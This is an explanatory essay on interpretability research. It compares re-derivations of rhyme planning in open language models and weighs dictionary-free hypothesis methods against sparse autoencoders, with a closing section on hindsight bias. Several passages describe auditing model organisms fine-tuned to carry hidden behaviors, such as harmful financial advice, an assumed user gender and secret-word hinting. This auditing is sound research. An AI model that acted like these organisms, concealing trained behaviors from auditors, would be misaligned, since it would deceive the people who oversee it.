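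Steering at the last word worked in all the models. In most of them, the steered lines ended in the new rhyme family about as often as ordinary lines rhymed correctly. The clearest exceptions were two small models that rhymed badly even without steering. Maar and colleagues used whichever layer and position worked best for each model and pair, which inflates the results somewhat. But if steering had no effect, picking the best of a few dozen layers could hardly produce a success rate close to the model's normal rhyming rate.

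A line can end in a new rhyme even if its earlier words don't lead to it, so the researchers added a regeneration test. They deleted the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. For example, a model that had written a rhyme for "brick" would be given only "And stood for years, enduring every". If it still tends to produce "trick" or another word in that rhyme family, the rest of the line must be leading to the rhyme. All the models did this more often than chance. Steered lines led to the new rhyme family about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one. In one example, Gemma2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

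In Gemma2 9B they also looked for the components that carry out the plan. Attention heads copy information from one token to another. The researchers steered at the newline and found points in the second line where this changed the model's choice of next word. They then ran the model without steering, but gave two attention heads the outputs they would have had with it. In the brick poem, the model's preference for the steered continuation over the original one went from −2.6 to 4.61, compared with 5.48 under full steering. The two heads therefore recovered

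$$\frac{4.61-(-2.6)}{5.48-(-2.6)} \approx 89\%$$

of the effect. Over four couplets, the figure ranged from 59% to 93%. Four examples from one model can't tell us how general this circuit is, but they go well beyond showing that a rhyme is detectable.

They then tried the approach on question answering. When they steered from "elephant" toward "whale" at the question mark, the model changed the article from "an" to "a" as well as the noun. Steering shifted the choice of article in all 23 models.

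### Remembering a rhyme or planning one

Successful steering at the last word of the first line doesn't distinguish between planning and improvisation, the two hypotheses that Lindsey and colleagues began with. Suppose researchers alter the representation of "brick" so that the model treats the first line as ending in an "-ain" word. A model that improvises will then end its second line in "-ain", because it looks back at the first line when it needs a rhyme. An effect at the newline is better evidence of planning, and Maar and colleagues found a pronounced one only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

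Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined this difference directly in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the coming rhyme word from the activations at a given token. In the largest model of each family, the probe did clearly better at the newline than at the first token of the second line. On ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the signal was specific to the rhyming task.

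To check whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui used activation patching. They ran each model on a second poem with a different rhyme, copied its activations at one token and pasted them into the run on the first poem. When they patched the newline at every layer, 67% of Gemma-3-27B's lines switched to the new rhyme. In each of the other 13 models, at most 7% did, although patching the last word worked well in all but the smallest Qwen models. In Llama-3.1-70B, for example, 2% of lines switched when they patched the newline and 75% when they patched the last word.

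In Gemma-3-27B, the last word controls the rhyme in the early layers, and the newline takes over around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads, which accounted for about 90% of the effect of patching the newline at its best layer. That figure is rough because the patching used only five pairs of poems, but steering with a difference of means gave the same pattern on a larger set.

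Llama-3.1-70B shows how a re-derivation could go wrong. A probe trained at the newline would find the rhyme there, but patching suggests that the model barely uses that information. Someone who knew the Haiku result and relied only on the probe might conclude that Llama plans in the same way.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, returned to transcoders, in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Ameisen had also worked on the Haiku study. The two researchers count something as planning only if one representation causes the model both to produce the planned word and to write a context that suits it. They found such planning on simple tasks. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model activates latents for "accountant" and so writes "an". The two smallest models always write "a".

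They found much less planning on couplets. Qwen-3 does little before it starts the second line. Latents that activate near the end of that line cause the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. This is close to the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Haiku. Their guess was sensible but wrong about Haiku, and it seems roughly right about Qwen-3.

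Maar and colleagues did report writing toward the rhyme in Qwen models. Their results differ from Hanna and Ameisen's partly because the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen steered a model toward a new rhyme, saved the line it wrote, and removed the last word. They then tested whether the remaining words made the new rhyme easier to reach than the wording of the original line did. They made almost no difference, though the results for the larger models leaned slightly toward planning. This test is stricter than regeneration, which a model could pass without planning. A model trained on a lot of poetry may have learned what kind of line tends to follow one ending in "true", and may therefore write words that lead to "you" without representing "you" in advance.

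The smallest models probably don't plan their rhymes at the newline. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) used pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line. He replaced all of Gemma 2 2B's activations at the following newline with those from the other poem. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention. He also injected rhyme words at the newline using transcoder latents. In one set of experiments, the injected word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 cases, while the rhyme at the end didn't change.

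Jacopin also objects that Maar and colleagues used the same multiplier for every model, although the steering vector's length ranges from 4.0 in one Llama model to 116.1 in one Gemma model. This range makes the objection look stronger than it is, because models differ in the overall size of their activations and a difference of means already reflects that. A better comparison would divide each vector's length by the typical length of the activations it changes.

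### What came with the published result

The table compares the Haiku study with its most direct re-derivation.

| Element | Lindsey and colleagues | Maar and colleagues | Inherited or new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Rhyming couplets | Rhyming couplets | Inherited |
| Variable | The planned word and its sound | The rhyme family | Inherited in a coarser form |
| Token position | Newline | Newline and last word | Newline inherited |
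| Type of intervention | Change activations at one token, then read the next line | The same, with a difference of means in place of latents | Inherited, except for the direction |
| Criterion of success | A new final word, and earlier words that suit it | The same, measured by rhyme rates and regeneration | Inherited idea, new measurements |
| Generality across models | One model | 23 models | New |
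| Last word as a steering site | Appears in the graph as the source of the rhyme sound | Works in all 23 models | New |
| Question answering | No test of steering toward an answer noun and its article | Steering changes the noun and its article | New |

The inherited items differ a lot in value. A researcher could find the token position by trying every combination of token and layer, even though the position sounds like the most specific clue. A first line has only about a dozen tokens and Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers, so there are roughly 750 combinations, and sampling 20 lines for each would take about 15,000 short completions. Anyone who tried only the newline, the inherited position, would also have missed the effect in most open models. Maar and colleagues found it at the last word because they tested other positions too.

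The type of intervention wasn't new either, since researchers had been patching and steering language models for several years. The Haiku study gave them a reason to intervene at the end of one line and look for effects throughout the next. It had also found evidence of rhyme planning, which makes it much easier to justify building datasets and testing 23 models.

These results don't reproduce all of the original finding. A difference of means between two rhyme families gives one direction for the whole change. It wouldn't show that a model represented both "rabbit" and "habit", or that "rabbit" led to a comparison, which then led to "like". Hanna and Ameisen make a similar point about probes, which can support the same kind of causal test but need retraining for each task and give less detail about the intermediate steps.

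By March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues had shown that one model plans in some poems. No one yet knew which open models use the newline and which rely on the last word. The later work showed this, and the dictionary study could not have.

### Was the hypothesis already available?

The idea that language models plan in some form was already old by 2025. According to Hanna and Ameisen, Pal and colleagues used a model's activations in 2023 to decode tokens it had not yet written, though they didn't call this planning. They also didn't propose that the model chooses a distant word and writes toward it.

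In the same year, a writer on an online forum asked whether language models anticipate what they will say, and suggested poetry as a natural place to look. The writer discussed a GPT-3 poem about an angry turtle in which "true" rhymes with "you", and noticed that the model had prepared for the rhyme by writing "with" just before it. The writer thought it plausible that a model might think in pairs of rhymes and that this might influence its other choices along the way, which is a fair description of the Haiku result from two years later.

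But the writer didn't believe it. They noted that a model could learn which words tend to follow a line ending in "true" without any foresight. This possibility is also the main difficulty with the regeneration test. The writer then tried GPT-4 on tasks where thinking ahead should help, such as unscrambling "broke he saw the" into "he broke the saw", but it kept failing. The writer found no clear example of anticipation and concluded that models could probably write sophisticated text without it. The post didn't propose where in a model a planned rhyme might be, or how to intervene on one.

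Several studies from 2024 came closer to the internal mechanism. Maar and colleagues cite three that found representations of implicit planning in particular models. Wu, Morris and Levine asked whether models prepare information for later tokens. Men and colleagues looked for look-ahead in planning problems. Pochinkov and colleagues tried to extract the content of an upcoming paragraph from activations, and their later work did this just before the model began the paragraph, which is similar to finding a planned rhyme at a line break. None of the three had proposed that candidate rhyme words shape the line leading up to them. In February 2025, Dong and colleagues trained probes on the prompt to predict features of the stories that models were about to write, and called the result planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could also predict the future output of a model that only counts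 0, 2, 4, 6, which needs no plan.

The newline had precedents too. Lindsey and colleagues mention earlier findings that models store information about sentiment on commas and about time on the periods after headlines. Someone who knew that work might well have looked at punctuation and line breaks first.

So by early 2025 researchers had the general idea of planning, a suggestion to look for it in rhymes, and some reason to look at line breaks. None of this earlier work combined them into the claim that Lindsey and colleagues made. Hanna and Ameisen describe the Haiku study as unique in offering causal evidence, because earlier studies of language models had mostly shown that information about the future was present.

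People disagreed about how likely the claim was. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* described the finding as contrary to conventional wisdom "in at least some quarters". One forum reader was shocked that the Anthropic researchers hadn't expected it, since models had for years written poems that seemed impossible without anticipating a rhyme. One of the researchers replied that they had never doubted planning in general, but had held several hypotheses, and that this kind of planning wasn't obviously the best one until they saw the evidence. The researcher added that such mechanisms often seem obvious afterwards. This account is milder than having "set out to show" that the model didn't plan, but on either account they considered planning a possibility before they looked.

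### What an unaided search would have needed

The Haiku researchers therefore didn't need a dictionary to think of planning, but they did need evidence strong enough to make them give up the other hypothesis. The attribution graph directed them to the newline and to particular words, and ordinary interventions supplied the remaining evidence. In this case the dictionary helped locate and specify a hypothesis that people already had in a vague form. That is less than proposing it from nothing, but the added detail made the decisive experiments possible.

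Anthropic could probably have discovered the newline's role another way. Its researchers had full access to Haiku and could have patched every token of the first line between poems with different rhymes. If Haiku resembles Gemma-3-27B, patching the newline would have had an unusually large effect on the rhyme. The experiment would have suited a team testing whether the model improvises, because if it does, nothing at the newline should control the rhyme. The researchers would have learned that the model planned something there, but not that it had "rabbit" and "habit" as candidates.

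Outsiders would have had a harder time discovering rhyme planning unaided. Of the 23 models that Maar and colleagues tested, only the two versions of Gemma2 9B and the two versions of Gemma3 27B showed a pronounced newline effect. Gemma3 came out in the same month as the Haiku study, so a researcher working before then would have had to choose Gemma2 9B. In most other open models, patching would have shown that the last word controlled the rhyme and the newline had almost no effect, which a researcher who expected improvisation would have taken as confirmation.

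The forum post comes closest to an unaided attempt. Its writer had the hypothesis but didn't know the answer. The writer used only prompts, had no access to the models' activations, and came away unconvinced. This is weak evidence that prompting alone would not have led to the finding, because it was one person's attempt, relied mostly on puzzles instead of poems, and used models that may not have planned their rhymes.

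The later successes add little evidence that a simpler method would have found the mechanism unaided. Maar and colleagues, and Ma and Rui, show that steering and patching can test for a planned rhyme with modest resources once someone has suggested where and why to look. Their results are convincing, partly because the same methods give a negative answer at the newline in most models. Neither group set out to learn whether it would have thought of the experiment without the Haiku study, and both acknowledge that they built on it.

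Nobody has published a re-derivation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. All the comparisons above involve other models, some of which seem to lack the mechanism, so a failure in Qwen-3 or Llama doesn't show that a simple method would have failed in Haiku. Patching succeeded in Gemma-3-27B, so it probably would have worked in Haiku too, but only Anthropic can check.

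## Cheap methods that propose hypotheses without being told the answer

The argument from hindsight doesn't apply to a method that proposes its own hypotheses, as long as the people running it don't know which one is right. Several methods that don't use a dictionary now work roughly this way, and researchers have compared some of them directly with dictionaries. Keeping the answer entirely out of these experiments has proved hard.

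### Reading out an ordinary probe

The probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues includes two case studies of flawed datasets. In both, the researchers started with the dictionary latent that best separated the dataset's two classes and looked at what activated it.

One dataset contains texts by people and by ChatGPT-3.5. A single latent ranked a random text from one group above a random text from the other 82% of the time. Its automatic label was "statistical or numerical data and measurements", but it mostly responded to periods and other punctuation. The researchers then tallied the last tokens of the texts and found that the AI texts more often ended in a period and the human texts in a space. A classifier could therefore do well without learning anything about how an AI writes.

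They initially counted this as a point in favor of dictionaries. Later they reached the same conclusion with an ordinary logistic regression probe:

1. They trained the probe on the model's activations at the last token of each text, with the labels "human" and "AI".
2. They ran the model over about 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large general collection of text, and computed the probe's score at each token.
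3. They averaged the scores for each distinct token and dropped tokens that occurred fewer than ten times.
4. They sorted the tokens by average score and read the top of the list.

At least six of the top ten tokens contained a period. The list also included the letter Q and the marker that opens each text, so a reader would have had to ignore some noise.

Steps 2 to 4 are untargeted. They would run the same way for any labels, and nobody had to mention punctuation. The labels came with the dataset. The researchers took the choice of dataset from the dictionary. They already knew that this dataset had a flaw, and they knew what it was when they read the list.

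The choice of dataset probably saved them little work. They had 113 datasets, so ten tokens for each would have made a list of 1,130 tokens, which a person could read in an afternoon. Most of the lists would presumably have shown words that fit the task, so a list full of periods would have stood out. The idea of reading out a classifier this way didn't depend on dictionaries either, since researchers used language models to explain single neurons before explaining millions of latents that way. So the probe would quite likely have exposed this flaw unaided if someone had run the read-out on every dataset.

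Other flaws might have been harder to see. The best latent for recognizing headlines from Barack Obama's presidency responded to strings of numbers. Another latent separated three news datasets almost perfectly, apparently by responding to the length of the text. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a probe might also reveal such flaws, but they report the token list only for the human and AI texts. The list averages scores over distinct tokens, so it seems poorly suited to revealing length.

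The other case study used CoLA, a dataset that labels English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent responded to ungrammatical text. When it responded to a sentence labeled grammatical, the label often seemed wrong, as with "He will can go". An ordinary probe also suggested that some labels were wrong. The sentences labeled grammatical that it most confidently classified as ungrammatical included "In front of them happen". The researchers then had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote contradicted 25% of CoLA's labels.

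This re-derivation relied more on knowing the answer, because listing a probe's most confident disagreements with the labels is already a search for bad labels. But that check is routine, so someone might have run it without knowing the answer. The dictionary still had an advantage, because its single latent was right considerably more often than the probe on the sentences where the vote contradicted the label. The latent wasn't trained on CoLA's labels, which probably explains why it didn't reproduce their errors.

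Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge two further advantages of dictionaries. Public websites already hold labeled latents, which saves work. A dictionary can also list many features of differing importance, while a probe blends everything that separates the two classes into one direction. If the punctuation had been only the third most important difference, other tokens might have kept it out of the probe's top ten.

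### An agent with a store of activations

An untargeted method could get around this limit by removing each concept after finding it. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) does this with an AI agent called HARP. The paper compares a dictionary to a lossy database, because training a dictionary compresses a huge collection of activations and loses whatever the collection covered badly. HARP instead keeps the collection and searches it.

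To build the store, they ran the model Gemma 2 9B over about 3,900 documents from the Pile and saved the activation at every token, along with the surrounding text. This gave 26 million entries for one layer.

The agent receives an activation vector $\mathbf{a}$ but never sees the text that produced it. It retrieves about ten of the most similar activations in the store and reads the passages around them. If several are about music, the agent hypothesizes that $\mathbf{a}$ represents music. It averages the activations from those passages, subtracts the average of some contrasting ones if it has any, and scales the result to length one. This gives a direction $\mathbf{u}$, which it then projects out:

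$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - (\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{u}$$

The agent searches again with $\mathbf{a}'$. If the results no longer include music, the agent accepts the concept and looks for a theme in the new passages. If they still include music, the agent picks better examples or removes several directions at once.

The main test used 200 summaries of bills in the US Congress and 200 short passages from Wikipedia. Balasubramanian and Feizi averaged the activations over each passage and asked for five concepts. They compared HARP with a public dictionary and with an activation oracle, a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer questions about activation vectors. GPT-5-mini scored how well the five concepts covered the passage and, separately, how well they covered a list of concepts written by people. HARP's coverage was 1.9 times the dictionary's and 1.6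 times the oracle's. GPT-5-mini also rated HARP's concepts as more important to the passage.

Nobody told the agent what any passage was about, so this isn't hindsight in the usual sense. However, its designers knew the test sets, and some of that knowledge got into the method. The store at first contained so little legal text that no nearby activation captured what a bill was about. HARP did well on the bills only after they added a small set of other legal documents. They present being able to add documents as an advantage over dictionaries, which would need retraining, and it is one for a working researcher. But someone had to notice the failure and know which kind of text was missing.

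The agent's instructions also end with example concepts for it to match, including "Law and Crime", "Political figures", "Warfare" and "Castles". These look a lot like topics from the two test sets. This hint can't explain the whole result, because HARP also won when the judge compared its concepts with the passage and penalized generic answers.

The comparison was uneven in other ways. The dictionary was trained on the order of a billion activations, far more than HARP's store held. But HARP could take up to 25 steps for each passage, whereas the dictionary method only ranked the active latents and gave their labels to a small language model. Balasubramanian and Feizi also used a general dictionary, although the study that introduced these test sets for dictionaries trained a new one on each dataset. A dictionary trained on bills might have done much better on them.

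Most of HARP's other results are targeted. To detect a concept, the agent is given its name, writes 25 pairs of sentences that differ in that concept, and computes a difference of means. On ten concepts, HARP scored 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.88 for the oracle and 0.70 for the dictionary. When the wrong examples were deliberately similar, HARP scored 0.86, the oracle 0.76 and the dictionary 0.69. HARP also steered better than the dictionary. These are good results for a method without training, but like the earlier evidence, they concern known concepts.

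Guessing a secret word is closer to discovery. Other researchers had fine-tuned 20 models to give hints about a word without stating it. The agent knew there was a secret word but not what it was. It searched the store once and guessed from the passages it retrieved. It was right or nearly right 73% of the time, compared with 80% for the oracle and 51% for the dictionary. The paper's abstract lists this among the tasks on which HARP beat both rivals, but the oracle clearly did better.

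Every correct answer in the main test was the topic of a passage, and anyone allowed to read the passages could have listed these topics. So HARP shows that an agent can propose concepts from activations without a dictionary, at least when the concepts are familiar.

### Describing how two models differ

Comparing two models, which researchers call model diffing, comes closer to real discovery because often nobody knows what has changed. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared a method that uses only language models with one that uses a dictionary. Both methods start with two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts.

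In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. A program groups similar differences, and the language model summarizes each group as one hypothesis, such as "Model A gives shorter answers". In the dictionary method, a third model with a dictionary reads all the answers. The researchers pick the latents that activate much more often on one model's answers than on the other's, and a language model turns them into hypotheses.

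They tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, a judge decided whether the described behavior was stronger in one answer, without knowing which model the hypothesis pointed to. Let $n_+$ be the number of prompts where the judge picked the predicted model, $n_-$ the number where it picked the other, and $n$ the total. Then

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_-}$$

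Earlier work had combined frequency and accuracy in a single score, roughly $(n_+ - n_-)/n$, which equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A hypothesis about a behavior that appears in 10% of cases, always in the predicted model, scores 0.1. So does a hypothesis about a behavior that appears in every case but in the predicted model only 55% of the time. Someone auditing a model for rare, dangerous behavior would much rather have the first hypothesis.

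Three language models also rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for how interesting and how abstract it was. The last measure was the share of hypotheses the judge accepted on the data they came from.

The two methods scored about the same on accuracy, frequency and interest. They differed mainly on abstraction, where the simpler method averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 and the dictionary method between 2.4 and 3.5. For example, both methods detected that a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. The simpler method's hypothesis described this directly, while the dictionary method's hypothesis described more pipe and hyphen characters. The simpler method also usually had more of its hypotheses accepted.

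The Gemini comparison is the best evidence in this study against the argument from hindsight. The differences were undocumented, so neither the methods nor the researchers had an answer to work from. When the researchers checked the hypotheses by counting, they found tables in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and equations in 5.2% and 11.1%. These were real discoveries made without a dictionary, although not exciting ones. The raters gave the hypothesis about tables the lowest possible score for interest.

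The other two comparisons used model organisms with known hidden behaviors. One was a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, and both methods detected that it gave harmful advice. Only the simpler method detected that the model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. The other was a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman, and neither method detected that assumption.

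There was probably nothing to find in the Gemma model. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to bring out an assumption about gender. Even on those, fewer than 7% of answers contained one, and the fine-tuned model made such assumptions no more often than the original.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested models from the same source, and HARP identified the assumed gender 94% of the time. But the agent already had the concept "gender" and needed only to read from the activations which gender it was. The dictionary reached 72%, but only after a filter kept just the latents whose labels mentioned gender. Without the filter, it did no better than chance. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because HARP could read activations and Kempf and colleagues used only the models' answers. Still, the gap between 94% and nothing illustrates how much it can help to have the concept named in advance.

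### A difference of means with no named concept

A method that reads activations can sometimes propose a hidden behavior without being given its name. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. They ran both versions on the opening of 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

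$$\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{x}^{\text{tuned}}_{n,j} - \mathbf{x}^{\text{original}}_{n,j}\right)$$

Here $j$ is the token's position and $N$ is 10,000. This is a difference of means between models on the same prompts, so nobody has to choose a concept.

The researchers interpreted the resulting vector in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word and looked at the output. They also used it to steer the fine-tuned model on 20 ordinary requests. One of their models had learned a preference for cats from training data that contained only sequences of numbers, so searching the data would not have revealed it. For this model, the first method produced words including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Under steering, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced a "cozy cat coffee".

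They gave these clues to an agent running on GPT-5, which had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. It received no hints about the subject and could send each pair of models five prompts. Another language model graded its answer from 1 to 5. Across 33 model organisms, the agent got at least the broad subject right in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that had no clues but could send 50 prompts. The agent with the clues earned a grade of at least 4, which requires specific details, in 30% of cases, compared with 1% for the agent without them. Even when it could send no prompts, the agent with the clues identified the broad subject in 82% of cases.

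So a method that takes almost no compute can return a good hypothesis about an unknown change inside a model. But none of the agents had a dictionary, so we don't know how one would have compared. The agent was also told there was a fine-tuning purpose to discover.

Minder and colleagues warn that the task may be unrealistically easy. They think the models overfit because every training example shared the same subject. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged above 2. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The method works well on most existing model organisms, but that doesn't show it would work on a model that picked up a strange behavior during normal training.

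### Where dictionaries proposed more

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result on the other side. Its method, mentioned earlier, selects the latents that best predict an outcome and uses those latents' labels as hypotheses. The selection can use LASSO, a form of regression that gives most of its inputs zero weight.

Movva and colleagues compared the dictionary with alternatives that can also propose hypotheses unaided, such as prompting and topic models. On synthetic data, where they knew the right hypotheses, they scored each method by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a method misses right answers or adds wrong ones. The dictionary beat every alternative by at least 0.06, a modest lead. On real data, it produced about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses. It also used 10 to 100 times less computation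 than recent methods based on language models.

This is better evidence for dictionaries than finding something first, because the alternatives had the same chance to find it. Nobody had a list of right answers for the real data. The method is also easy to extend. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) points out that any statistical model can do the selecting, so a researcher can control for explanations they already have and ask what else predicts the outcome.

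A more recent toolkit uses dictionaries for a wider range of tasks. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026, first circulated in December 2025), Jiang, Sun and colleagues ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which latents each text activated. They then compared groups of texts by counting how many in each group activated each latent. Kempf and colleagues adapted this method for their comparison.

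Jiang and colleagues compared models' answers and found that the dictionary's hypotheses described larger differences, on average, than hypotheses from two methods based on language models. Those methods used two to eight times as many tokens as the dictionary. One finding was that xAI's Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models.

The dictionary's advantage was clearer when the researchers looked for unexpected correlations. Among 990 other texts, they hid ten with odd combinations, such as Croatian with lots of emojis and baseball rules with slang. They recovered the combinations by looking for pairs of latents that often appeared together but whose labels had little in common. A language model that read all 1,000 texts found the combinations only some of the time, and shuffling the texts changed which ones it found.

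This is to be expected because the dictionary had about 61,500 labeled latents, which form roughly 1.9 billion pairs. A computer can count how often each pair occurs together, but a language model has to pick out the right pair while reading. A dictionary therefore saves an enormous amount of searching when the goal is to find correlations. None of the simpler methods above had to search a space anywhere near that size.

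Jiang and colleagues also found a correlation of this kind in real data. In a sample of 10,000 examples used to train the model Tulu 3, latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with latents for "hope" in the responses. Those responses contained the sentence "I hope it is correct." Tests on new prompts showed that Tulu 3 had learned to say this, especially for problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes for coding problems. A language model looking through the same data missed the correlation. A count of repeated phrases would probably have found the sentence, but not the kinds of prompt that trigger it.

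### How much each comparison tells us

These studies disagree partly because they gave the two sides different amounts of help.

| Study | Better at proposing | Did anyone know the answers? | Reference answers | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Dictionary first, probe later | Yes, from the dictionary | None beforehand | No comparison |
| Balasubramanian and Feizi | HARP, on topics of passages | The designers did, the agent didn't | Concepts listed by people | More training data for the dictionary, more steps for HARP |
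| Kempf and colleagues | About even | For the fine-tuned models, but not for Gemini | For the fine-tuned models | Similar numbers of hypotheses |
| Minder and colleagues | No dictionary tested | The designers did, the agent didn't | Yes | Ten times as many prompts for the agent without clues |
| Movva and colleagues | Dictionary | For the synthetic data only | For the synthetic data only | Much less computing for the dictionary |
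| Jiang and colleagues | Dictionary | For the planted differences and correlations only | The same | Fewer tokens for the dictionary |

When researchers build a test with known answers, they can count what each method misses, but they can also adjust a method until it does well, as the legal documents show. The comparison of the two Gemini versions had no known answer, so researchers could not adjust a method to match it, but nobody can say whether both methods missed the most important difference. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

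Hindsight can also be about methods. Jiang and colleagues found that their dictionary beat language models at describing differences. Kempf and colleagues then improved the language-model method, also changed the dictionary method, and found that the two tied. They knew which method they had to match, but not how the two Gemini versions differed. Knowing this weakens a result much less than knowing the answer would. It helps explain why nobody had built the stronger language-model method earlier, and the improved method can be reused on the next pair of models. Anyone who claims that a dictionary beats prompting should therefore say which prompting method they mean.

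The budgets depend on whether one counts training. The dictionary used less computing in Movva and colleagues' comparison and fewer tokens in Jiang and colleagues'. But Jiang and colleagues used a dictionary that the company Goodfire had already trained, and their token count leaves out the cost of training it. If training costs $T$ and each analysis with the dictionary saves $s$, the dictionary pays for itself after $T/s$ analyses. For example, if training cost $30,000 and an analysis cost $5 with the dictionary and $20 without it, breaking even would take 2,000 analyses. Someone who downloads a free dictionary saves money from the first analysis.

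The results also don't fully fit the rule Peng and colleagues proposed, that dictionaries do worse with known concepts and especially well with unknown ones. Describing how two Gemini versions differ is a search for unknown concepts, and the dictionary only tied on that task. HARP beat a dictionary at listing topics that the agent didn't know. Dictionaries seem to have the clearest advantage when the task is to search a very large number of combinations or to predict an outcome from many texts at low cost.

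Methods without a dictionary can therefore propose hypotheses, and in those cases the critics' success isn't just hindsight. But so far they have proposed only flaws in datasets, topics of passages, secret words, and broad changes in what a model says or was trained on. The successes that Movva and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues had with dictionaries are also about texts. None of these comparisons tested whether either kind of method could find a mechanism with several steps, like the ones for rhyme or addition.

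Balasubramanian and Feizi say that HARP's tools can't express computations that run across several layers. Given the activation at the newline in the poem about the carrot, an agent like theirs might well retrieve passages about rabbits. With a separate store for each layer, it could even try every token and layer of a short poem in a few hundred runs. But to learn that the idea of a rabbit came from the sound of "it" and led to the word "like", it would also need tools to intervene on the model and trace the effects from layer to layer.

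## Hindsight bias, forecasts and pre-registration

Whether a low-effort method would have found a mechanism depends on how easily someone would have guessed it, and people usually judge that after they know the answer. One of the researchers on the rhyme study recalled an example from the Anthropic team's earlier work on a very small language model, in which some latents responded to the word "the" only in particular contexts. The researchers suspected a bug in their setup and had to think and experiment for a while to understand why such latents would be useful to the model, though the reason now feels obvious.

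The likely explanation is that a model predicts the next word better if it registers whether "the" appears in a contract or a recipe, because different nouns tend to follow. Once someone has heard this, they can hardly imagine suspecting a bug. The recollection may also be inaccurate, since people are bad at remembering what they used to expect.

### How knowing the outcome changes a judgment

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, reprinted 2003) describes six versions of one experiment. Students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar historical event or a patient in therapy, then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying what had happened, with a different outcome for each group, so three of those groups read something false.

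One passage described a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The average probability of a Gurka victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among those who read that the Gurkas had won. In all 24 such comparisons across the six versions, people who had read that an outcome happened rated it more likely than people who didn't know the outcome. Reading the outcome raised its probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points, roughly doubling the odds.

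Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated, on a seven-point scale, the relevance of the British officers having learned caution "only after sharp reverses". The average rating was 4.28 among students who were not told the outcome and 5.78 among those who read that the British won. Hindsight probably has a similar effect on how people see the finding that models store information about sentiment on commas. The finding seems to suggest the role of the newline in a rhyming couplet, but mainly to people who already know about that role.

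Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. This reduced the average difference only to 9.2 points. When he asked another group to guess the answers of students who had not known the outcome, the difference was 8.7 points. A critic who sincerely tries to imagine the field before a finding faces much the same difficulty.

People misremember their own forecasts too. In early 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were on President Nixon's upcoming trips to China and the Soviet Union. After the trips, the same people overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. The researchers could detect this only because they had kept the original answers.

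These effects are moderate. Doubling the odds of something with a 2% chance raises the chance to about 4%, which wouldn't make an obscure hypothesis look obvious. But Fischhoff found that the odds changed more for outcomes that had seemed less likely, and none of his outcomes started below 6%. He also gave every participant a list of the possible outcomes, so his experiments don't measure the bias for a mechanism that nobody had thought of.

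Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success with 890 participants and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. But the evidence for hindsight bias comes from far more than this one paper. Lunney and Johnson (2012), in *Not So Obvious After All*, cite a 1991 meta-analysis of more than 120 studies.

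Lunney and Johnson are interested in patents, where people routinely have to make this judgment. An invention qualifies for a patent only if it wasn't obvious when the inventor made it. Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, tested how people decide this, using two inventions that had been the subject of lawsuits, a baseball marked with finger positions to teach pitching and a fishing lure with salt in the plastic. Participants read about the earlier technology and the problem, but only some were told the solution. For the baseball, 24% of those who weren't told the solution judged that a solution was obvious, compared with 76% of those who were. For the lure, the figures were 23% and 59%.

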